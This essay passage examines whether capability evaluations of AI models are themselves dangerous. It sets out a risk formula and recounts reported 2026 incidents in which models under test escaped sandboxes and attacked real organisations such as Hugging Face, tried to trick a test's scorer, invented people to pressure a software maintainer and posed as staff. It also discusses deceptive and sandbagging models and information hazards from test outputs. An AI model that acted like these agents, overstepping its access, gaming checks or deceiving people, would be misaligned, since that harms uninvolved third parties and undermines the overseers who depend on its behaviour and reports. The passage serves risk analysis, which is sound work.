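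Karnofsky compares the problem of testing an AI system to that of King Lear, whose daughters flattered him while he was deciding who would inherit his kingdom and turned on him once they had it. An AI system with ambitious aims might behave well in every test because the testers can still modify it or shut it down. Volkswagen's diesel engines similarly ran their emissions controls fully only during laboratory tests. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by measuring cars on the road and working out how the cheating device operated. Giving an AI system a real opportunity to take over, to see what it does, would be reckless, and nobody can yet reliably read its intentions from its weights.

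Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument further in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behavior is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Testers could try to fool an AI into believing it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that can be fooled this way is different from one that can recognize or create a real chance. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can safely test only systems too weak to kill them, and must then rely on an untested theory to predict how stronger systems will behave.

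This argument is strongest for a system that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, and much weaker for the thresholds that developers use now. For example, a browser inside a sandbox is the same browser that people run at home, so a model that can break into one can probably break into the other. Testers can measure that skill without giving the model any chance to take over a country. They may also learn from mistakes with models that are dangerous but can still be stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more optimistic researchers about whether those lessons carry over to far stronger systems, and testing a weaker model cannot settle that disagreement.

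### Seeing a failure and explaining it

AI testers can record a great deal, including every command a model runs, just as engineers can measure the strain on a wing. But the testers usually cannot trace a particular success or failure to particular weights. Karnofsky explains that developers build these systems by trial and error and end up with a vast set of numbers that does the task for reasons nobody fully understands.

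An AI model could also hide its flaws from the people testing it, which a wing cannot do. Karnofsky imagines developers who change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving them less often. They can't tell from this alone whether the model has become more honest, better at lying, or better at judging when it would get caught. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation.

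Karnofsky also worried that the models of the time were too weak to show the behavior that researchers most needed to study, as if doctors had only mice to experiment on. That worry is less pressing now. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that leading models had already shown some deception. They regard deception as an important engineering problem, but expect testers to have advantages, such as being able to look inside the model and use other AI systems to help detect deceit. These advantages are real, though how much it helps to look inside a model depends on how well researchers learn to interpret what they find.

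A short test may miss the behavior anyway. Anthropic, another large AI developer, put its model Mythos Preview through a new 24-hour review before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behavior appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on connected systems, which are hard to reproduce in a day. A metal part that passes a static test may also crack after years of repeated loading, but engineers know about fatigue and test for it separately, while AI testers often do not know which conditions they have left out.

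### Does the hazard belong to training?

A capability evaluation does not make a model dangerous, whereas the load from a hydraulic jack breaks a beam in a destructive test. An untested dangerous model would be just as dangerous, but its developer would not know. On this view, the comparison with destructive testing is misleading, because the developer took the risk during training and the evaluation only reveals the result.

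Most of this is right, and it is consistent with METR's advice that developers should forecast what their next models will be able to do, avoid building models they cannot handle, and test for dangerous capabilities before staff start using a model widely. An argument against testing is a bad one if it ignores the alternative, which is an untested model in daily use.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a model has already crossed a threshold. Let *r* be the monthly chance that it causes serious harm while its developer is unaware of the danger, and *s* the lower monthly chance once the developer knows and has tightened security. Without a test, the developer would stay unaware for *T* months. The test has a chance *d* of discovering the crossing and a chance *q* of causing the harm itself. As long as all these risks are small, the test reduces the total risk when

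*d* × (*r* − *s*) × *T* > *q*.

With invented figures of 0.5% for *r*, 0.1% for *s* and six months for *T*, a test that was certain to discover the crossing would remove 2.4 percentage points of risk. It would be worth running if its own risk was 1%, but not if it was 3%. A test with an even chance of discovering the crossing would remove 1.2 points, only slightly more than the risk it added if that risk was 1%.

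McKernon and Shovelain explain why *q* may not be zero, although the objection treats it as if it were. They describe evaluations as "implicitly additive" because testers give a model new prompts, tools, environments and systems, and may end up with something more dangerous than what they set out to test. They are especially concerned about tests in which people instruct a model to act as an adversary. A company that hires people to attack its own network trusts them not to exploit the flaws they find, but testers cannot assume the same good faith of an AI.

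How much danger elicitation adds depends on the method. Better prompts and repeated attempts leave the weights as they were, and a thief with a copy of the model could use them too, so they reveal that the model had already crossed the threshold. Extra training changes the weights. If testers train a model further on hacking tasks and the new version can do what the old one could not, their servers now hold a more dangerous file than any they held before. If the old version needed only a little extra training to reach the threshold, that is a good reason to protect it as well, but the testers still created the version that crossed it.

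Tools and access mainly affect the chance of a harmful event. A model that can write an exploit but has no way to run it can cause harm only through people who read the exploit. If the same model is connected to a command line and a network, it may be able to attack a computer directly. A model's access can also change during a run, for example if it finds a password. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. He thinks testers should reassess what the model can do whenever it gains new capabilities, and decide again whether the task should continue.

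So McKernon and Shovelain's reply refutes the claim that tests add no danger, but part of the hazard still comes from training. A thief can steal a model that nobody has evaluated. The two stages also overlap, because developers often train models by having them attempt tasks with tools, much as they do in evaluations. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* notes that OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during a training run, before the evaluation in which others attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

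McKernon and Shovelain recommend getting as much information as possible per unit of risk. To find out whether a model can escape its sandbox, they would first ask a cooperative model to try, and use a hostile one only when there was nothing more to learn from the cooperative one. Engineers do something similar when they test a pressure vessel with water instead of air. However, testers cannot be sure that a model is as cooperative as it seems, whereas engineers can see whether a vessel contains water. The recommendation still reduces the risk, because a model that hasn't been instructed to be hostile is probably less likely to do damage if it escapes.

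### Slower and reversible harm

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the assumption that crossing a threshold brings disaster close. They distinguish capability, the capacity to do specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change one's environment. Unlike capability, which a model has wherever it runs, power depends on people connecting the model to things and letting it act. They accept that capability will probably keep rising, but think people can continue to limit power through monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

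They also expect most defenses to work outside the model. A phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password, may look like any other email, and a model that writes one has no way to check whether its link is malicious. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack whoever wrote the message. The same tools that help attackers find software flaws can help software makers find and fix them first. If this is right, a danger threshold depends partly on the world's defenses. A model that could do severe harm this year might do little next year with the same weights, because the software it could have attacked has improved.

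On this view, a crossing inside a laboratory is a reason to strengthen defenses and limit access, but much less of an emergency than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by acting against its developer's intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to find out. They would also object to the formula above. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes, so any figures for *q* and *r* would be guesses. The influenza dispute lends some support to this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can forecast.

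The argument that change will be slow is stronger for benefits than for harms. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that many bottlenecks lie between a rise in capability and its effects, good or bad, and that they would take decades to overcome. He added that this was especially true for anyone trying to make AI useful across the economy. A hospital that adopts an AI system has to retrain its staff and needs the system to work nearly every time, while an attacker may need only one success and does not have to reorganize anything.

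The summer of 2026 gave mixed evidence on their view. OpenAI's testing environment gave its models more power than the testers realized, which fits the distinction between capability and power well. The incident fits less well with the 2025 essay's claim that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, because the harm came from a developer's own evaluation. The harm was serious but recoverable. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express, but kept operating.

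Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents would take serious investment in new methods. They were cautiously optimistic that control could keep pace. That is a forecast about what companies will do, but OpenAI had not used the methods already available.

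### What engineers can lend

Some engineers have to build things they cannot fully test. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, had colleagues who built a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the package for heat, vibration and radiation on Earth but could not rehearse the flight, yet the package worked the first time.

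In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes how high-reliability engineering teams work. They know exactly what a device should do and in what conditions, and they understand how it works well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They then run many tests, more to compare long lists of measurements with their predictions than to see whether the device passes, because any mismatch may point to something they have overlooked.

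Byrnes doubts that anyone can write such a specification for an AGI. An engineer can say how much noise a sensor may have, but nobody in 1994 could have written down what Jeff Bezos should do each day to build Amazon. An AI able to found and run a company like that would be valuable because it worked out things its owners had not. A list of prohibitions would be easier to write, but he expects a clever system to find loopholes in it.

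Byrnes also does not think that gradual testing gets around the problem. If people feared that a bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere, they would learn little by exploding one a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, and so on. This comparison assumes that the smaller explosions give no warning. If they produced a measurable effect that grew steadily toward the dangerous point, and physicists understood why, the smaller tests would be very useful. Byrnes's broader point is still sound, because people need that understanding to apply the results to a larger bomb.

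He still thinks that AI developers badly need engineering practice, since it is the only known way to get something right the first time in a new situation, and that they are nowhere near having it. One reader of his post suggested starting with things that engineers do understand, such as electricity, and building a switch that would reliably cut the power to a data center. Similarly, in a test, high-reliability engineering can help more with the sandbox than with the model. Nobody can specify everything a model should do, but engineers can specify that the sandbox should let through only the connections that the testers have approved, whatever the model tries.

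### One run in a sealed room

Suppose a model past a danger threshold runs once on a computer that has no outside connection and holds the only copy of the model. When the run ends, a timer erases the weights and everything the model wrote, and nobody ever looks at the results.

A model that can reach nothing outside its test environment, and leaves behind no copy or output, is about as harmless as a broken beam, even if it has crossed the danger threshold. So capability alone does not make a model hazardous, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that its surroundings matter. But with no surviving output, nobody learns anything from the run.

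For this to be a test, some information has to leave the room. Suppose the computer reports only a whole-number score from 0 to 100. The 101 possible scores can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits of information. Even a 100-byte program takes up 800 bits, so the model could not send one out in its score. The testers can therefore limit how much information leaves, but they have no upper bound on the harm from believing the score. If the model deliberately did badly, the developer might conclude that it was safe and release another copy trained in the same way.

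Now suppose one person sits in the room and reads the model's answers before the timer goes off. The weights and connections are the same, but erasing the computer no longer erases everything, because the reader can remember an answer and use it. The model might also persuade the reader to do something. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, the danger remains, because a reader may willingly use an answer that is valuable to him.

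The reader has changed the hazard without changing the model, but changing the model would matter just as much. If the model could write only harmless text, such as cooking recipes, the reader could memorize every answer and leave the room without posing a danger. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would also lower the risk, as long as the refusals held and the testers had left them in place. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues on similar grounds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

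Someone who reads a dangerous model's answers might learn a working attack, whereas an engineer who reads the strain gauges on a wing doesn't learn how to break other people's wings. The testers can't avoid this risk by having nobody read the answers, because a score alone doesn't show how the model succeeded. Most cyber evaluations are less contained than a test in which the model only answers questions. They give the model computers to attack and a network to reach them over, so the testers also have to know exactly where that network ends.

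## Harm by escape: the test incidents of 2026

In 2026 several teams of testers misjudged what their models could reach or what the models would do with their access. Models under test got onto the public internet, and some broke into the computers of organizations uninvolved in the tests. An escape is any effect that a model under test has on systems outside its sandbox, whether or not it had to break through a barrier.

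These incidents bear on the first premise of destructive testing, that failure damages only the specimen and the rig. They also provide the first real data on *q*, the chance that a test itself causes harm.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the most its models could do, the company ran them without their usual classifiers. OpenAI's August technical report identifies two models in the incident, GPT‑5.6 Sol and a research prototype of about the same size. OpenAI had trained the prototype, which did most of the damage, to be persistent and to work with other agents (an agent is one running copy of a model together with its tools), and did not intend to release it.

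On July 8, agents got past the controls on the test network and reached the public internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's live production systems. They ran commands on 41 production workers, which process datasets for users. They also took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories, along with some private data. On the way, they misused a customer's account at another company and broke into someone else's application on a cloud service.

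Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, eleven days after the agents first escaped, an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd activity on its systems, and on July 20 it connected that activity to the intrusion.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the test. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, where agents were using a shared internal service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. It continued until July 4, when the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, one day before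 the escape. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI asked two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to review what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the reviewers counted about 1,200 agents exchanging some 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The count excludes agents that used the board in May and June.

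The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test when they attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Hugging Face was in danger because the agents guessed that it held something useful. Testers would find it hard to list in advance everyone a model might make that guess about.

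The number of agents mattered too. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents share a message board, the others can follow it. METR found that within hours of one agent's discovery at Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it. Discoveries could also be used after the runs that produced them had ended. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

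### Anthropic's missing barrier

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which the company's model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude had broken into the live systems of three organizations. All three incidents involved tests built by Irregular, a security company that designs and helps run cyber evaluations for AI developers.

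Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude had no barrier to overcome in Anthropic's tests. The instructions for each test told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Each task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's search for the text led it onto the real internet.

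The incidents involved three versions of Claude, which differed in how they behaved once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, was assigned to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

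Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would not be acceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

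An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it found that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before it published its account. Neither had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that the newest of the three models had behaved best. That evidence looked weaker by September, when the company published a longer assessment. Researchers had restarted the research model from earlier points in its run and found that it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was also found to have deleted records at its target. The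 first search had missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, and this brought the total to seven runs.

### A connection left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. It gave seven models a cyber challenge on practice networks in 122 runs, with the developers' classifiers switched off. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two.

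In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. AISI does not call this an escape, because the connection was open by design, but the maintainer, like Hugging Face, had not agreed to take part in a test.

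Other developers had cases like Anthropic's. Meta disclosed in August that one of its Muse models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration during a test by Irregular and hacked another company. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test by Irregular, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

Such incidents continued despite the publicity. In October the AI safety company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon never to give up on finding the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a benchmark belonging to the research organization Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours, looked for administrator credentials on Epoch's real website, and sometimes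 posed as Epoch employees. They did not reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Trajectory Labs admitted that it should have asked Epoch's permission. Its experiment was not a hacking test, and the company now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Were the models past a danger threshold?

OpenAI had not classed either of its two models as Critical for cybersecurity at the time, since Astra was the first to get that label. A High rating would not have required safeguards during an internal test. The break-in was evidence that the prototype was near or past the Critical level, because agents running it had found unknown flaws and used them against live systems with nobody directing them. However, the definition requires "many" critical systems, and the agents broke into only one company's servers.

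AISI was testing a Mythos model, which Anthropic already considered too dangerous for general release. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software against such models. Skeptics thought the company was exaggerating. Kumari notes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic limited both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 to selected organizations because of their hacking ability.

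In its July account, Anthropic does not say that Opus 4.7 or the research model had passed a danger threshold, though it later described the research model as roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The Associated Press reports no classification for the Meta and Google models.

A developer's classification did not reliably predict which tests would hurt somebody. Opus 4.7 needed only basic techniques to break into a real company. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam. A model far below a danger threshold can still do modest harm, and crossing the threshold mainly increases the harm an escape could do.

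Testers also have to choose a sandbox before the test shows how capable the model is. Engineers don't know the strength of an untried structure either, but they can design the rig for the highest load that the jacks can apply. AI testers have no equivalent maximum to design for, so a sandbox that suits the developer's current classification of the model may be too weak to contain it.

### Six runs in 141,006

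Anthropic's July figures give a rate of 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 runs. It is tempting to use this number for *q*, and it sounds small. But if every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in during another 141,006 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,501)^141,006,

or about 99.8%. A developer that tests on this scale should expect break-ins even if they are rare in any single run.

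The figure is also a poor guide to future tests. Published counts from the same year support very different rates:

| Count | Runs with harmful actions | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July review | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September search | 7 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

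For its September search, Anthropic added records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. These additions made the rate thousands of times lower without making any cyber test safer.

The July figure has the same weakness, because it averages over different models and tasks. The chance of a break-in is the chance that a connection is open multiplied by the chance that the model misuses an open connection. If only 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had an open connection, the rate among those runs would be 6 in 1,410, or 1 in 235. Every run in AISI's test had internet access, which probably explains much of its higher rate, although AISI counted attempts as well as successes. An average that includes runs with closed connections is of little use for predicting what will happen if testers leave a connection open by mistake.

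The harmful runs were also not independent. Four of Anthropic's six came from a single exercise, and one partner had built the environments for all six. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. There were far fewer separate mistakes than harmful runs, so a developer could have no incidents for a year and then several from one new mistake.

The rates also count only detected cases. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident that was by then about six months old. Australia's prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics in June. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may turn out to be trivial.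 In November California sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The cases that companies disclosed over the summer were clearly not the full number.

Finally, the models keep changing. More capable models should raise the rate because they are better at finding an open connection and breaking into whatever lies beyond it, though better training may lower it. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. With differences that large, testers cannot infer a new model's rate from the records of its predecessors.

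### What the incidents cost

None of these incidents caused catastrophic harm. Hugging Face probably suffered the most, since agents gained administrator-level access to several of its server clusters. OpenAI rebuilt one of its own clusters that had been compromised and shut down the prototype. The organizations that Claude attacked lost credentials and data. Other people lost time, including the maintainer who had to work out whether the colleagues he was arguing with were real. Some people speculated that AI had caused a series of outages in November at the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, but investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

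The damage stayed limited partly because the models kept to their exercises and mostly took what might help complete them. Alert people and existing defenses also stopped some attempts. The public registry, for example, automatically removed Mythos 5's package. This was fortunate, but the testers had not arranged it, whereas the BORAX-I scientists had planned their test so that public safety would not depend on luck.

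Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was arguing for slower development, and nothing that happened in 2026 came close to what he forecast. But if he is even roughly right about the possible damage, we cannot establish from experience that such tests are safe. In the shelving example, a possible loss of $300 billion was acceptable only if its chance was below one in a million. Even if Anthropic had found no break-ins in its 141,006 runs, the calculation used for laboratory infections would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 47,000 per run, and a single evaluation may contain thousands of runs.

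### Were these only configuration errors?

Some critics of the industry blame the incidents on the companies' lax security, and Anthropic's July account partly supports them. It described the company's incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

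Anthropic reasoned that Claude had been told to break into a target and told that it had no internet access, but had an open connection that nobody had told it about. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so such details do not prove that a target is real. Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the runs live, or told Claude which systems it was allowed to attack. The safeguards on Anthropic's released models would also have blocked the attacks. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

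Anthropic withdrew part of this argument in September. In July it had treated Claude's written reasoning as good evidence of what Claude believed, but after closer study it concluded that the reasoning was biased toward whatever allowed the task to continue, and that the models had been reckless. In October it added that Mythos 5 had been very hard to turn away from the attack in AISI's test, even after researchers told the model that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. This is almost certainly true, and it is the best point in favor of the objection.

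The sandbox is part of the test. If a rig throws a piece of metal across a factory because somebody left a bolt loose, the test has still injured the person it hits. The decision rule should therefore use the chance of outside harm from tests as people run them, including their mistakes. Lipsitch and Inglesby made the same point about the accidents at the CDC. With AI, the people harmed by a mistake may work for a company where nobody has heard of the test.

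Rising capability also makes old mistakes more dangerous. A model that cannot break into anything can run with an open internet connection for months without hurting anyone. AISI wrote that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The harm came from both the wrong setting and the model's capability, so it makes little sense to blame only the setting.

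The objection is weaker in OpenAI's case, because its agents broke through a barrier using previously unknown flaws that checking the settings would not have revealed. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might have prevented the break-in but would have left the same flaws for a later model to find. In November OpenAI reported that it had added monitoring of most uses of its models, and that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

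Some of the configuration errors also came about because testers wanted realistic tests. In OpenAI's case at Irregular, its models broke into a real website with the same name as an invented company. A person familiar with these tests said that the companies had not fully agreed on how to run them, and that the sandboxes had internet access to make the results realistic, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI opened its connection for much the same reason. Testers will keep being tempted to allow internet access, because they want to know what a model could do for an attacker, who would have that access.

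Testers can still learn something with the connection closed. In October, the Canadian company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8‑Flash‑Next, a model from Alibaba, when the model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*. Cohere could not tell whether this was deliberate or an accident of the model's training. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet, but Cohere still learned what the model would try to do.

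## Harm without escape: leaked knowledge, stolen models and misuse

Even if every sandbox in 2026 had held, the tests could still have caused harm in two ways. Testers take the results out of the sandbox, and some results are dangerous to know. The model also still exists after the test, so someone can steal or misuse it.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He pointed out that research can be hazardous if it produces information that an enemy would want. A capability evaluation can produce such information, because testers may ask a model for something new, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw.

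### Who chooses the load

The breaking load of the 777's wings is public, but almost nobody could use it to do harm. The load on a wing comes from the aircraft's weight, the weather and the pilots' maneuvers, none of which depends on what Boeing publishes. A saboteur would use explosives or cut something, and it would make no difference to them whether the wing could hold 150% or 154% of limit load.

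Publishing the results of a destructive test is generally safe unless the product is meant to resist people. A burglar can use a report of how long a lock withstood drilling and where the drill went in. An attacker could also use a report of which bullet went through a vest, or how heavy a truck had to be to break through a barrier. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard, because the information makes an enemy stronger. The attacker can choose a load just above the published limit. Buyers still need to know what protection they are getting, so makers often publish a rating from a proof test but not the details of how the product finally failed.

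Somebody may want to misuse the results of testing a lock or an AI model. A report on a lock helps a burglar only against locks of that design, but an exploit that a model writes during a test works against any computer running the flawed software, including computers whose owners have never heard of the model.

### Outputs, methods and news

A test can release a dangerous output, a method of getting such outputs, or the bare news that something is possible.

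The model's output is the exploit, the toxic molecule or the laboratory protocol itself. Bostrom calls the risk from such specific information a data hazard, and gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. Anyone who obtains the output needs neither the model nor the testers' skill at using the model.

An elicitation method is useful only to someone who has a suitable model, but that person can use it repeatedly. If a prompt raises the chance of success at some task from 2% to 50% per run, an attacker would need two runs on average instead of fifty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest where rivals could cooperate, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

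Even a sealed computer that reported only a score could reveal that something is possible. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb can make others more likely to build one. Suppose a criminal group would have to spend $5 million to get a model to do something that would bring in $20 million, and thinks the chance of success is 10%. The expected gain is $2 million, less than the cost, so the group does not try. If it then hears that a laboratory has succeeded and raises its estimate to 50%, the expected gain rises to $10 million and the attempt is worth the money, even though the group has learned nothing about how to do it.

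News can be hazardous even when the facts are already public. An attacker has many possible methods and limited time to investigate them, so a warning about one of them may spare the attacker a long search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small American company to speak at a conference about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, uses AI to look for new drugs, but its staff had never thought about misuse. Their software designed molecules, normally rewarding useful biological activity and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the exercise, they made it reward toxicity instead.

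In less than six hours, the software listed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic. Fabio Urbina, who worked on the exercise, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it felt "a little surreal" because it was so similar to the company's ordinary work.

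Nothing escaped from the company's server. According to *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post on company chief executive Sean Ekins's website, nobody made or tested any of the molecules, or looked into whether chemists could make the new ones. The dangerous output was therefore a list of predictions, some of which are probably wrong.

Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published an article about the exercise in 2022. They withheld the list of molecules, although people emailed to ask for it, and left out details of the method. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides, Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers cut further details. Readers still learned from the article that such an exercise was possible.

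von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more. This is a good reason to doubt that the list would have helped a poisoner much. A poisoner would still have to make the substance and deliver it, and could attempt that with an agent that chemists have known for decades. The objection does less to answer the company's main point, which was that anyone could obtain similar software and data while people in its own field had given little thought to misuse.

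Publication brought the warning to people who could act on it. Ekins lists contacts that followed with the White House, the FBI and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. But his closing slide also asks whether it should have happened at all, and advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before they start. Doing so afterwards is too late because, as the article put it in a passage quoted on the forum MetaFilter (*it's about ethics in drug discovery*), the researchers could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

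### What testers hold back

Some AI testers now do the same kind of editing. From April 2 to April 9, 2026, SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 with the biological content filter switched off. One of its evaluations took the model through designing a protein for a potentially harmful purpose. The model often refused, but some of its refusals contained the answer. In one, it declined to recommend a design tool, then named suitable ones while explaining why it could not help.

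SecureBio quotes that refusal in its report but replaces the harmful purpose and the correct answers with descriptions in brackets, so readers can see how the refusal failed without learning what the model revealed. SecureBio did publish that the version it tested scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, and outperformed every human expert who had taken it. The questions leave out overtly hazardous material, so SecureBio had limited the danger before anyone ran the model.

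*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons could unintentionally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. As with the ferret experiments, the substitutes are safer but provide weaker evidence, because success at them may not carry over to the dangerous task.

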